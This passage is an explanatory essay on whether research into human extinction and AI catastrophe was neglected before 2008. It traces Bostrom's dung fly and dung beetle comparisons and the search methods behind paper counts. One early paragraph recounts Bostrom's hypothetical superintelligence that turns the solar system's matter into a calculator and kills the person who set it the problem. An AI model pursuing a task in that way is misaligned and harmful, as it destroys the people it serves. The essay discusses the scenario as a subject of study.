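# Evidence that extinction and AI catastrophe research was neglected before 2008

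## What was said to be neglected, and how neglect can be measured

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about dangers that could end humanity's future, and he offered this as a reason for more research. Others repeated the comparison, and over time it became a factual claim that almost nobody before about 2008 studied how humanity might go extinct or how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a global disaster. One can test this claim by counting papers, researchers or funding, but the result depends heavily on how one defines the subject and "neglected".

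### What belongs to the subject

Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while genocide is local and terminal. He called global, terminal risks "existential" and defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

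Bostrom's definition of existential risk is wider than extinction, because it includes futures where people survive but never regain what they lost. It is also strict, because the damage must be permanent. Bostrom classed a conventional world war as endurable, along with a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, since humanity could eventually recover from either. He also excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, so somebody who spent the 1990s modelling one was not working on existential risk by this definition.

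In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers defining existential catastrophe as human extinction and finds that the definition needs two changes. Humanity will die out at some point, if only because of the eventual heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. Extinction also need not be a loss if equally intelligent and sentient descendants replaced *Homo sapiens*. Her revised definition still omits cases that worry people in the field: a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level for good, a permanent world dictatorship, or climate change that permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support. A study of permanent dictatorship would therefore belong in a count of papers on existential risk but not in a count of papers on human extinction.

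Global catastrophic risk is a much larger category, of which existential risks are an especially severe subset. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use the term loosely for a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They include a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, even if some region escapes unharmed, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They leave the threshold between those points vague. Many past events exceeded the upper point, including the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu and both world wars.

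Counting research on global catastrophic risk, rather than only on existential risk, therefore gives a far larger total. Research on a repeat of the 1918 influenza is research on a global catastrophic risk, and most of it has nothing to do with existential risk. Working definitions also differ. In a bibliography of the field compiled at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a risk is catastrophic from roughly 10 million deaths, and existential if it would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization. This definition of existential risk includes collapses from which people might later recover, which Bostrom's does not.

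The category of AI catastrophe groups risks by cause instead of severity. It covers harm to humanity on a global scale, up to extinction, caused by advanced AI. Bostrom gave an early example in 2002, in which people build a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind, and ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. The boundaries of this category are also uncertain. CSER files writing on superintelligence under AI but acknowledges that papers on lethal autonomous weapons might also belong under war. A paper on a factory robot that injures a worker may concern harm from AI, but it falls outside the category because the harm is not global.

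Besides severity and cause, anyone counting papers has to decide how directly a paper must address the danger. CSER counts a paper only if it is explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of a global catastrophe. That includes a paper on the odds of an asteroid killing everyone, but excludes one on the geological traces of a past impact, as well as anything about art, fiction or religion. Bostrom presumably had a restriction like this in mind, because in the same paper as the dung fly remark he acknowledged a "vast literature" on the strategy and politics of nuclear war.

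### Why 2008

The 2008 edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* gave the subject a common name. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) surveys writing that uses the term "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". It traces the first term to Bostrom's 2002 paper and reports that the second was not in general use before the 2008 book.

The book also changed how people worked on the subject. Seth Baum (2009), reviewing it for *Risk Analysis*, named five earlier works, by John Leslie (1996), Martin Rees (2003), Richard Posner (2004), Jason Matheny (2007) and Cass Sunstein (2007). Each had a single author, whereas the new volume had 25 across 22 chapters, including one on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Baum wrote that independent research communities had previously studied the hazards one at a time, but that one could now see a field emerging. Both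 editors were at Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute used its *Global Catastrophic Risks* web page to advertise a conference for that July on "this neglected area".

So 2008 is a convenient boundary, but it marks a change in vocabulary and organisation, not in the hazards. A search of the literature of the 1980s for "global catastrophic risk" will find next to nothing, even though scientists were already studying such risks. One example is nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Jehn and colleagues point out that scientists have discussed it for decades but that this work hardly appears in their survey, probably because research on nuclear war is older than the formal study of global catastrophic risk and has always been a separate subject. A near-zero count for those years therefore shows when the phrase came into use, but very little about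 when the research began.

### What "neglected" can mean

A neglect estimate is any count of papers, people or money offered as a measure of how little attention a subject receives. The conclusions it can support depend on the kind of neglect in question.

Absolute neglect means that few works exist. Bostrom partly meant this when he wrote of how little "systematic work" there was. It can be measured with a single count, as complete as possible, of papers or of the people and budgets behind them. But there is no agreed threshold for "few", so even with a perfect count, people could disagree about whether the research was neglected.

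Comparative neglect means that a subject receives less work than some other subject, which is what the dung fly remark literally asserts. Testing it requires counting the papers on both subjects in the same way, in the same database, for the same years. The result depends heavily on which supposedly less important subject is used for comparison, because a body of work could easily include more papers than there are on one insect but far fewer than there are on another.

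A subject can also be neglected relative to its stakes, meaning that it gets less work than its importance warrants. This is the sense Bostrom cared about most. He thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and argued that even at about 1 percent the subject would deserve very serious attention. Judging neglect in this sense takes more than a count of papers. It also requires a view of how likely and how bad the catastrophe is, and of what more research could achieve. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede this last point in a footnote, saying that a scientist who succeeds at something fairly unimportant may do more good than one who fails at something important. Someone who accepts Bostrom's stakes might therefore consider even a literature of 10,000 papers too small. It is also possible to accept every count of the literature and still deny that AI catastrophe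 was neglected in this sense, on the grounds that nobody could have studied it usefully in 1995.

The dung fly comparison is persuasive in large part because it blurs these senses. It compares quantities but leads listeners to a conclusion about priorities.

### Counting papers

Three databases matter for the paper counts. Scopus, which the publisher Elsevier launched in November 2004, covers peer-reviewed journals, conference papers and selected books, and lets users search titles, abstracts and keywords. Google Scholar, also from 2004, indexes the full text of articles, books, reports and theses on the web. It has wider coverage than Scopus but less control over quality. OpenAlex, a free catalogue announced by a nonprofit in 2022, held 271.3 million works in November 2025, according to *OpenAlex* (Borrego and Urbano, 2025).

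All three databases are newer than Bostrom's dung fly remark, so he cannot have used them to check it. Every count that uses them is retrospective and depends on how well they now cover the older literature. Elsevier's *Content Coverage Guide* lists 90.6 million Scopus records as of March 2023, about 68.7 million of them with an abstract, and warns that older items in particular may lack one. Borrego and Urbano found no abstract for 40 percent of works in OpenAlex. When the abstract is missing, a search often has little beyond the title to match. That probably matters less for a paper on dung beetles, whose title is likely to name the beetle, than for an essay on the end of civilization, which could have almost any title. The unit of counting is also a little arbitrary. Scopus indexes a book of separate chapters both as a whole and chapter by chapter, so the 2008 volume alone would count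 as 23 records.

The easiest way to estimate neglect is a keyword count, the number of documents a database returns for a word or phrase, without anyone reading them. Jehn and colleagues began this way in July 2024, when they searched OpenAlex for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and got 3,437 documents. Some were irrelevant, such as papers that used "existential risk" in connection with a patient's illness. The search also missed relevant work, such as Jehn's own study of seaweed as food after a nuclear war, which mentions neither phrase. A screened count includes only the documents left after people read the titles or abstracts and apply a stated rule of relevance, like CSER's. Screening removes irrelevant papers but can't add relevant ones that the search missed.

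These two kinds of error have standard measures. Precision is the share of the documents found that are about the subject, and recall is the share of all documents about the subject that the search finds. Borrego and Urbano cite an example from outside this field, a check of OpenAlex's records for the École des Ponts, a French engineering school. The database retrieved 93 percent of the school's publications, which is high recall. But 24 percent of what it retrieved belonged to other institutions, so precision was only 76 percent.

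Searches that find more of the relevant papers usually return more irrelevant ones too. Jehn and colleagues used two search phrases, while CSER searches titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for 29, including "doom", "apocalypse" and "end of the world". CSER's broader search finds more of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones, so CSER needs people, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgements, to sort the results.

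If both measures are known, a raw count can be corrected. Multiplying the documents found by precision gives the number of relevant documents found. Those are only a fraction of all the relevant documents, and the fraction is recall, so dividing by recall gives the total:

estimated true number = documents found × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a search returns 200 documents, and a reader judges 30 of a random 50 to be relevant. Precision is then 0.6, so the 200 contain about 120 relevant papers. To estimate recall, the reader takes 40 papers already known to be relevant from another source and checks how many the search found. If it found 16, recall is 0.4, and the estimated number of relevant papers is 200 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 300. The original count of 200 is a third below this estimate. Screening for relevance without correcting for recall would give 120, which is even further from 300.

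Recall is the weak point in this calculation. With only 40 test papers, a 95 percent confidence interval for recall runs from about 0.25 to 0.55, which puts the total anywhere between roughly 220 and 480. The test papers are also unlikely to be typical. People know of them because others cite them, and they tend to use standard vocabulary, so a search finds them more easily than it finds obscure work. True recall would then be lower than the estimate, and the true total higher. CSER's procedure shows how this bias can arise. The compilers compared their results with an existing bibliography. When a listed publication was in Scopus but missing from the results, they added keywords that would find it, if any seemed specific enough. This is a sensible way to build a search, but the same bibliography can then no longer fairly test the search's recall. If all the test papers come from one database,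 the corrected total also leaves out any work that database never indexed.

A comparison between two subjects requires correcting both counts. Suppose, in the same invented case, that a search for the comparison subject returns 1,000 documents with precision and recall both at 0.9. The errors cancel and the estimate stays at 1,000. Correcting both counts lowers the ratio from five to one to a little over three to one. A ratio of raw counts is right only when precision divided by recall is the same for both subjects, and there is good reason to doubt that it was before 2008. People writing about the end of humanity did not yet share a name for their subject, as entomologists do for the dung fly. A keyword comparison for those years therefore probably exaggerates the gap, unless irrelevant uses of the search phrases happen to offset the relevant documents it misses.

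## Who said the subject was neglected, and on what grounds

Most of the statements from before 2008 that the subject was neglected come from Nick Bostrom. He supported them with a comparison to research on an insect, a list of four works and a remark about money, but gave no count of papers. He first published a count in 2013, using a different insect for the comparison.

### Leslie's complaint in 1996

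The Canadian philosopher John Leslie complained about inattention to extinction some years before Bostrom did. His book *The end of the world* (1996) surveys the ways humanity might end, from deadly diseases to accidents in high-energy physics. The publisher promoted it as the "first comprehensive survey" of these dangers, and criticized politicians and philosophers who "continue to ignore the manifest dangers facing future generations".

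If the book was the first comprehensive survey, then there was absolute neglect before 1996, but only in the sense that nobody had brought the whole subject together. Publishers often call their books the first of their kind, though, and this publisher's description gave no evidence for the claim. The second complaint is about whether politicians and philosophers took the danger seriously, not how much research existed.

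Leslie (1996) himself made a different complaint in *The end is nigh*, an article in the British weekly *Times Higher Education* on 16 February 1996, a month before the book came out. He attacked what he called "bad philosophy", meaning ethical theories on which the extinction of all intelligent life would be no tragedy. He added that such doctrines would threaten human survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". He also accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, of rejecting worst-case estimates to reach a consensus that would sway politicians.

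In his 1990s article, Leslie worried that experts played down the worst outcomes or, in the case of some AI researchers, welcomed them. He did not claim that there was little scholarship on extinction. He wrote of "numerous climatologists" who feared runaway warming, and of people in AI who often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century.

### The dung fly, 2002 and 2003

Bostrom presented an early version of *Existential Risks* in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. In section 9.1 of the published paper, he argues for raising the profile of existential risks. He admits that researchers always conclude that their own field needs more research, but insists that in this case it is true. He ends the section by remarking that existential risks have received less "scholarly work" than the "life-habits of the dung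 fly".

Bostrom gives no number and cites nothing for this sentence. Elsewhere in the paper he cites sources even for small points, such as the share of sociologists who think they are better at their jobs than their colleagues, and his numbered references run past 100. The sentence comes straight after a joke about researchers and reads more like a quip than a finding. But Bostrom did seriously believe that the subject was neglected. At the start of section 9, he lists "the comparative neglect of the whole area" among the features that set existential risks apart.

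The remark is also hard to test because it is unclear which earlier work counts. It is very probably true if only general studies of threats to humanity's whole future count, since there were few besides Leslie's book, but it can hardly be true if the subject includes the "vast literature" on nuclear war that Bostrom acknowledged.

A year later, Bostrom (2003) repeated the comparison in *Human extinction*, a three-page entry for the *Encyclopedia of Population*. He called it remarkable that there had been so little systematic study of the topic, "less than on the life habits of the dung fly". He had replaced "scholarly work" with "systematic study", which leaves out passing discussion, and existential risks with human extinction, a smaller category. Both changes make the claim narrower and so easier to defend.

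Bostrom also qualified the claim in the next sentence, writing that "some particular threats have been studied". The bibliography in the online version of the entry, *Extinction, Human*, lists eight items, including Leslie's book and works on asteroid impacts, particle-collider accidents and self-replicating nanotechnology. None of them is about flies. Because people consult encyclopedias for facts, a reader in 2003 had good reason to assume that somebody had checked the claim.

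### The four works, 2005 to 2009

From 2005 Bostrom mostly supported the claim of neglect by listing the existing studies, rather than by comparing their number with research on the dung fly. In *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems* (Bostrom 2005), a talk at TEDGlobal that July, he named existential risk as one of humanity's three biggest problems. According to a transcript by the language-learning site HOPE English, he told the audience that there had been "only four studies on this in recent years" and that it was "a very neglected area". He listed a book by Leslie, an estimate by the astronomer Martin Rees, a work by an author he did not name, and a long paper of his own.

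At that point in the talk he was discussing how likely humanity is to destroy itself, so the four studies were attempts to judge the overall probability of disaster. That is only a small part of extinction research. Such a list would not include, for example, engineering work on how to deflect an asteroid.

Bostrom also misstated figures in the talk. He said Leslie gave humanity a 50 percent chance of failing to survive the current century, but Leslie had written in 1996 of a 40 percent risk over 500 years. Bostrom gave the minimum reasonable probability from his own paper as 20 percent, when he had written 25. He was evidently speaking from memory, so "only four" is better taken as a specialist's impression than as the result of a search.

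Bostrom (2006) repeated the claim six months later in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, an article for politicians and business leaders. It appeared in January 2006 in *Global Agenda*, the annual publication of the World Economic Forum. He wrote that the topic "has been remarkably neglected, with few systematic studies". He named the same works, and this time identified the third author as Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar.

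He cited Rees and Posner on the size of the risk, not on the amount of research. He quoted Rees as giving civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century, and Posner as calling the risk "greater than is commonly supposed". Posner's phrase comes closer to a complaint of neglect, but it is about what people commonly believe, and people can underestimate a danger that scholars have studied at length.

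In the *Global Agenda* article, Bostrom also thought it sad that humanity had "not invested even a few million dollars to improve its thinking" about how to survive. He gave no source or budget. A few sentences later he praised NASA for mapping asteroids more than a kilometre across, as an example of a deliberate step to reduce existential risk. The two passages are consistent only if mapping asteroids does not count as improving humanity's thinking about its survival. He may have meant only general research on existential risk, but a reader could easily have taken the claim to cover all spending on such dangers.

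Bostrom put the claim most strongly later in 2006, at the Singularity Summit, which was hosted by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with the effects of machines more intelligent than people. In the transcript that appeared online in September 2007, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*, he described four books for a general audience as pretty much the "sum total of effort" that people had ever put into the question of human survival. He added, "I'm exaggerating slightly, but not as much as one would like to think." Later in the talk he spoke of "the complete neglect of existential risks".

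In 2005 Bostrom had described the four works as the recent studies of one question, the probability of disaster. A year or so later he described them as nearly everything that humanity had ever thought on the subject, though the list had barely changed and one of the four "books" was still his own article. He contradicted this stronger claim in the same talk by mentioning a paper that he and the physicist Max Tegmark had recently published in *Nature*. The paper gave a reassuring upper limit on the risk of a physics disaster, so it was research on an existential risk, yet it is not among the four.

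The last statement in this series is milder. In *The Future of Humanity*, a chapter in a companion to the philosophy of technology, Bostrom (2009) wrote that existential risks "have not received as much scholarly attention as they deserve", which is neglect relative to the stakes. As evidence he again cited the books by Leslie, Rees and Posner and his own paper, which he described as "three serious books and one major paper". The chapter came out in 2009, but its references list works from 2007 as forthcoming, so he probably wrote most of it before 2008.

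By then the list was going out of date. Baum's review of the 2008 volume named the same three books and two works from 2007, by Matheny and Sunstein. The list is still useful evidence that there were few general studies of humanity's survival. Bostrom knew the area as well as anyone, and when he tried to name such studies he listed four, so he probably did not miss dozens. His list is much weaker evidence about work on particular hazards, which he was not trying to list.

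### What they claimed about AI

None of these statements compares the amount of research on AI catastrophe with anything else. In his 2002 abstract, Bostrom wrote that some of the gravest threats had "gone almost unrecognized". He presumably had AI partly in mind, because he placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in his rough ranking of ways intelligent life might suddenly end, above engineered diseases and asteroids. But he did not say how much anyone had written about that risk.

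His references are weak evidence of neglect. Where he introduces the danger, he cites seven works in connection with superintelligence and one more for further analysis of how a machine with badly chosen goals might destroy humanity. One source is very little for a danger he ranked so high. But a reference list shows only what one scholar knew and chose to cite, and he was writing about every kind of existential risk at once, so he had little reason to be thorough about any of them.

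The summit talk is the nearest thing to a statement from the Singularity Institute itself, but the speaker, Bostrom, was a visitor at the institute's event. His title was "Existential Risks and Artificial Intelligence", although he told the audience that he would mainly discuss existential risks. He mentioned AI in a list of dangers and again at the end, when he suggested more research on particular risks "like those from nanotech, AI, and so on". He also recommended more "Friendly AI research", a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, used for work on building advanced AI that would be good for people. Bostrom did not say how much of this work already existed.

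Anyone who cites these statements as evidence that AI catastrophe was neglected before 2008 is therefore applying a general claim to a particular case. The inference is reasonable, since a danger that depends on future machines would naturally have attracted fewer researchers than nuclear war, but it still needs separate evidence.

### From dung flies to dung beetles and snowboarding

Bostrom returned to the comparison, this time with numbers, in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. A bar chart showed how many papers Scopus listed on four topics in August 2012. "Human extinction" had the fewest, behind dung beetles, snowboarding and the chemical compound zinc oxalate.

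The 2002 remark was about the dung fly, but the chart counts papers on the dung beetle. The two insects belong to different orders, and a search for "dung beetle" will miss most papers on dung flies. So the chart does not test the remark, although people often treat it as the evidence for that remark. In principle, there could have been more papers on extinction than on the dung fly, even if there were far fewer than on the dung beetle.

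The snowboarding example came from the same chart and was not added by journalists. Popular Science, in *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*, mentioned both "dung beetles" and "snowboarding" as examples from the paper. The magazine's writer called the comparison "amusingly wrong-headed", arguing that somebody will make a life's work of any topic that exists, and asked Bostrom to leave out "pointless criticism of other legitimate avenues of research". The writer did not dispute the numbers, but objected to the suggestions that beetle research matters less and that there is too much of it. Bostrom did intend the first suggestion, but the writer misread him on the second, because he was complaining that there was too little research on extinction.

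The BBC changed the claim. In its article on the paper, which the Oxford Martin School reposted as *How are humans going to become extinct?*, the BBC wrote, "Last year there were more academic papers published on snowboarding than human extinction." Bostrom's chart could not show this, because it added up papers from all the years in Scopus. The journalist probably mistook the date of the search for the period it covered. The claim about a single year may be true, but checking it would require a separate count.

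Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later gave the comparison its best-known form, writing that there are "more academic papers on dung beetles than the fate of H. sapiens". The journalist Kelsey Piper quoted him in *Vox* and called this "a bizarre state of affairs". Sandberg's claim is much broader than the chart, which counted papers for the phrase "human extinction". Projections of population or climate over the next few centuries are also about the fate of *Homo sapiens*, and including them would give a very different count.

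Piper's article prompted at least one reader to check. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019) is a post on a discussion forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The writer was usually suspicious of arguments based on search results but took this one seriously because it came from Sandberg. The writer found the 2012 chart in a paper Piper had cited, then ran new searches on Google Scholar. For the period since 2018, there were 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for human extinction.

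Each of these later versions describes the time when it was made. The BBC sentence covers a single year, apparently 2012, and the forum searches cover 2018 and the first weeks of 2019, so neither is evidence about the years before 2008. The chart is some evidence about them, because its totals include older papers. If Scopus listed few papers on "human extinction" in 2012, it must have listed even fewer from before 2008. But the beetle total also includes several years of later papers, so the chart by itself cannot show how large the gap between the two topics was when Bostrom first wrote about the fly.

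### Who was speaking

The evidence is weaker than the number of statements suggests, because most of them come from one well-informed man, Bostrom, or from colleagues and journalists repeating him. Bostrom alone made the statements of 2002, 2003, 2005, 2006 and 2009, and he also published the chart. Sandberg worked at his institute. The institute's 2008 web page about "this neglected area" advertised its own conference. Leslie wrote independently, but he made a different complaint, and Bostrom thanked him for comments on the 2002 paper.

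Most of these people stood to gain if others believed the claim. A philosopher who introduces a new category of risk gets more credit if there was little work on it before. In 2002 Bostrom had no institute to raise money for, and the copy of the paper on the journal's website gives his address as Yale. He became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and held the post until 2024, according to his CV. An institute that studies existential risk benefits when donors think hardly anyone else studies it.

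At the 2006 summit, he told philanthropists in the audience that even a tiny reduction in existential risk was arguably worth more than anything else they could do. His suggestions included research on method, new institutions and Friendly AI research. The first two fit his own institute fairly well, and his hosts worked on the third.

Bostrom could be right despite his stake in the subject, and he often volunteered facts that weakened his case. He acknowledged the literature on nuclear war, admitted to exaggerating at the summit, and warned in *The Future of Humanity* that people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. There is also an innocent explanation for why so few people made the complaint. People who have just tried to write about a subject are best placed to notice that it has almost no literature, and around 2002 very few people had tried to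 write about this one.

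## How the 2012 chart of paper counts was made and repeated

The 2013 bar chart supported with numbers what had been one specialist's impression. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom used it to support a single sentence near the end of the paper, where he called it "striking how little academic attention these issues have received" compared with less important topics. By "these issues" he meant the study of existential risks and of ways to reduce them. He did not discuss the numbers further, and in the caption he says only that they are for "academic papers on various topics", as listed in Scopus in August 2012.

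### How Bostrom got the numbers

The best clue to the method is that the labels under the four bars are in quotation marks: "dung beetle", "snowboarding", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". Scopus users put quotation marks around words to find them side by side. So Bostrom, or somebody helping him, presumably searched for each phrase and charted the number of documents Scopus returned. He did not mention reading any of the papers to check what they were about, and he probably didn't, because the chart was meant to make a quick point.

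Bostrom did not print the totals, so readers have to estimate them from the bars. In a manuscript version of the paper, the scale runs from 0 to 1,200 in steps of 200. Charting software usually ends the scale a little above the tallest bar, so that bar probably stands for roughly 1,000 papers. Short bars are much harder to read. A bar for 40 papers would look almost the same as one for 60, but 1,000 is 25 times 40 and only about 17 times 60. The chart is therefore clear enough to show that human extinction had the fewest papers, but too imprecise to show reliably how large the gap was.

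Bostrom also did not say which parts of each record he searched. Scopus users can search either titles, abstracts and keywords alone or all fields, which include each paper's reference list. The words "human extinction" are in the title or subtitle of Leslie's book, Bostrom's own 2002 paper and Matheny's 2007 article. A search of all fields would therefore count any paper that cited one of these works, even a paper about insurance. It would also count every ecology paper that cited even one study with "dung beetle" in its title. The two settings could give very different totals, so nobody can repeat the search exactly without knowing which one he used.

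He gave no range of years either, so the bars presumably cover papers from the oldest records in Scopus to the day of the search. That period includes more than four and a half years after 2007.

Bostrom's search was also narrower than his subject. Earlier in the paper, he divides existential risks into four classes: human extinction; permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never develop the most advanced technology; flawed realisation, in which they develop it but in a way that is hopelessly bad; and subsequent ruination, in which they use it well at first but then permanently lose their good prospects. Of these, the chart has a bar only for extinction. This probably made little difference to the total, since Bostrom remarked that most discussion of existential risk had been about extinction. He acknowledged a more serious gap in a note to the same sentence, where he wrote that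 a great deal of academic literature bears on individual existential risks. Few of those papers would need the phrase "human extinction".

### What the chart can say about the years before 2008

Scopus records include dates, so Bostrom could easily have counted only the papers from before 2008. He had no reason to, because he was complaining about the state of research in 2012. But for anyone interested in the earlier period, it matters how many of the papers in each bar were from 2008 or later.

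The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2023) looked up "human extinction" in the Google Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words appear in Google's collection of digitised books. Torres found that the phrase was rare before the 1930s and slightly more common after the Second World War. Its use jumped in the 1980s, as Cold War tensions rose, and fell as the Cold War ended. Since the 2000s, its use has risen sharply, "perhaps exponentially".

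If papers followed the same pattern as books, a large share of the papers in the "human extinction" bar came from the last few years before the search. If research on dung beetles was growing more slowly, removing those years would shrink the "human extinction" bar proportionately more than the beetle bar, and the gap before 2008 would be wider than the chart suggests. The chart does not show how fast dung beetle research was growing. Books are also an imperfect guide to papers because Google's collection includes novels, which can raise the frequency of "human extinction" without adding to research on it.

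The neglect that Leslie and Bostrom noticed may have been partly a temporary dip after the Cold War. Leslie complained about philosophers' attitude to extinction in 1996, and Bostrom made his dung fly remark in 2001 and 2002, when the phrase was either out of fashion or only starting to recover. Someone looking for current work in those years would have found less of it than a reader in the mid-1980s, at least under that name. The larger growth came later. Jehn and colleagues found about 10 documents a year on existential or global catastrophic risk in 2010 and more than 150 a year by 2023.

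At least one scholar, the health economist Jason Matheny, searched databases before 2008. For his 2007 article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, he searched EconLit, which covers economics, and the Social Sciences Citation Index. He found almost nothing on whether preventing human extinction would be worth the cost, as he reported in a passage reprinted in the Lifeboat Foundation's online profile of him, *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*. His search is better evidence about the period than Bostrom's chart because of its date, but it covered a much narrower topic. It would rightly have excluded a physicist's detailed study of how a nuclear war might kill everyone, unless the study also weighed the cost of prevention against the benefit.

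### The 2019 check

Nobody seems to have publicly repeated Bostrom's Scopus search, but the forum post *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* describes a similar search in Google Scholar, which the writer used for lack of a Scopus account. The writer reported "similar results for 2012", without giving figures, then limited the searches to work from 2018 onwards, in case the effective altruism movement had helped extinction research catch up. These searches took place on 4 February 2019, so they cover about 13 months.

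The writer searched for dung beetles in the singular and plural, and then tried increasingly generous searches for the other side.

| Google Scholar search, 2018 to 4 February 2019 | Results | Dung beetle results for each one |
|---|---|---|
| "dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 | |
| "human extinction" | 449 | 4.1 |
| "human extinction", "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 | 1.9 |
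| The same three phrases, plus terms for asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts | 1,180 | 1.6 |

Adding two more names for the subject to the search doubled the count and halved the gap. A search for "human extinction" alone, like Bostrom's, therefore found at most 48 percent of the documents that used any of the three phrases.

For the natural hazards in the last row, the writer searched for "asteroid detection" and "supervolcano" without extra conditions, but counted "gamma ray burst" only when the document also contained "human", "injury" or "danger". A gamma-ray burst is a brief, very intense flash of radiation from deep space, and most papers about them are ordinary astronomy. The extra condition was meant to keep only those about the danger to people. It probably did not work very well, because Google Scholar searches the full text, so an astronomy paper that mentions human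 error would also be counted.

Two other changes would have raised the extinction count even more, but the writer rejected both. Shortening "global catastrophic risk" to "catastrophic risk" almost closed the gap, but insurers use the shorter phrase for hurricanes and droughts. Adding "mass extinction" produced more than twice as many results as the dung beetle search, but nearly all of those papers were about natural history, such as the end of the dinosaurs, not future risks.

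Google Scholar lists some works only because other documents cite them, without having found the works themselves online. The writer then used a setting to hide these bare citations, which reversed the order. The dung beetle results fell from 1,830 to 1,080, while the longest risk search stayed at about 1,180. Bare citations had made up 41 percent of the beetle results and almost none of the risk results. The writer did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that entomologists publish a lot in small regional journals and museum bulletins, which Google Scholar is less likely to find online than a recent essay on existential risk.

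Hiding bare citations is reasonable, since they often include duplicates created by misspelled references. But some are real papers that aren't online, so neither 1,830 nor 1,080 is simply the correct number. Google Scholar's totals are also only estimates.

The reversal depended entirely on the natural hazards. Without them, the risk search had returned 940 results even with citations included, fewer than the 1,080 for beetles. With them, it returned 1,180. Assuming every beetle result was relevant, relevant results for beetles would again outnumber those for risk if more than about 100 of the risk results, or roughly one in twelve, were irrelevant.

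The writer then read a sample of papers from both searches. The beetle papers were all about dung beetles. The risk papers covered "a motley array of topics", many of them unrelated to existential risk, including physics papers that matched the gamma-ray terms. The writer concluded that beetles were still ahead once such papers were removed. There are no figures for how many papers the writer read or how many were irrelevant, so we can't calculate a corrected ratio. But because the threshold is one in twelve, even a small, casual sample is fairly convincing if many of its papers are off the subject.

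This shows only that, in 2018, there were more papers about dung beetles than papers about extinction that used one of the chosen phrases. The searches included no terms for nuclear war, engineered diseases or advanced AI, although Bostrom considers human technology a far greater danger than asteroids or volcanoes. Someone who added those terms and then read the results might have found more papers on extinction than on dung beetles. The writer was also cautious about what the numbers meant, and guessed that governments and others outside academia spend far more time and money on human extinction than on dung beetles.

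### Which way the errors run

The 2019 check reveals errors that affect Bostrom's chart as well. They do not all favour his side.

The biggest error comes from searching for one phrase when the subject has many names, which makes extinction research look smaller than it was. To explain why extinction would be terrible, Bostrom's own paper quotes a famous 1984 passage in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everybody. Parfit wrote of what would happen if "we destroy mankind", and a search of the passage for "human extinction" finds nothing. A search of titles would also miss *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?*, the short paper that Bostrom and Tegmark published in *Nature* in 2005.

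This problem is harder to fix for the years before 2008 than for 2018. The forum writer could double the 2018 count by adding the search terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", because researchers had adopted them by then. Hardly anyone used those terms before 2008, so adding them to a search of those years would find few more papers. The missing papers use words like "doomsday", "mankind" and "holocaust", or name only a particular hazard.

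Recall is probably also low because scientists study dung beetles directly, whereas human extinction is only a possible result of many things they study. An astronomer who cares a great deal about human survival may still never mention extinction in a paper on the orbits of large asteroids.

Bostrom's chart also undercounts papers on dung beetles, though it probably undercounts those on extinction by much more. "Dung beetle" is an everyday name for thousands of species, and specialists often use scientific names instead. Ecologists who reviewed the literature in 2018 searched for "dung beetle" together with the names of three groups, Scarabaeinae, Geotrupidae and Aphodiinae. A paper that used only one of those three names would not be in Bostrom's count.

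Irrelevant papers, by contrast, make extinction research look larger than it was. Psychologists use "extinction" for the gradual loss of a learned response, such as a fear, so a paper on "human extinction learning" matches Bostrom's search. So do literary scholars' papers about human extinction in novels. "Dung beetle" has hardly any other meanings, and every beetle paper in the 2019 sample was relevant. Excluding irrelevant papers would therefore probably have shortened the extinction bar and left the beetle bar about the same.

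Whether the missing papers could reverse the order depends on what counts as extinction research. Suppose the "human extinction" bar stood for 50 papers, all of them relevant, and the beetle bar stood for 1,000, with none missing. The totals would be equal only if the search had missed 19 out of every 20 relevant extinction papers. That is hard to believe if only papers explicitly about the end of humanity are relevant. Bostrom's note names four examples of such papers, and three of them have "human extinction" in the title or subtitle. He chose both the examples and the search phrase, so this test favors the phrase, but it does not suggest that the phrase misses nearly everything. If every paper on nuclear war, asteroid impacts and deadly pandemics is relevant, missing 19 out of 20 is entirely plausible. The chart is decent evidence that few papers discussed extinction by name, but almost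 no evidence of how many studied its possible causes.

### Choosing what to compare

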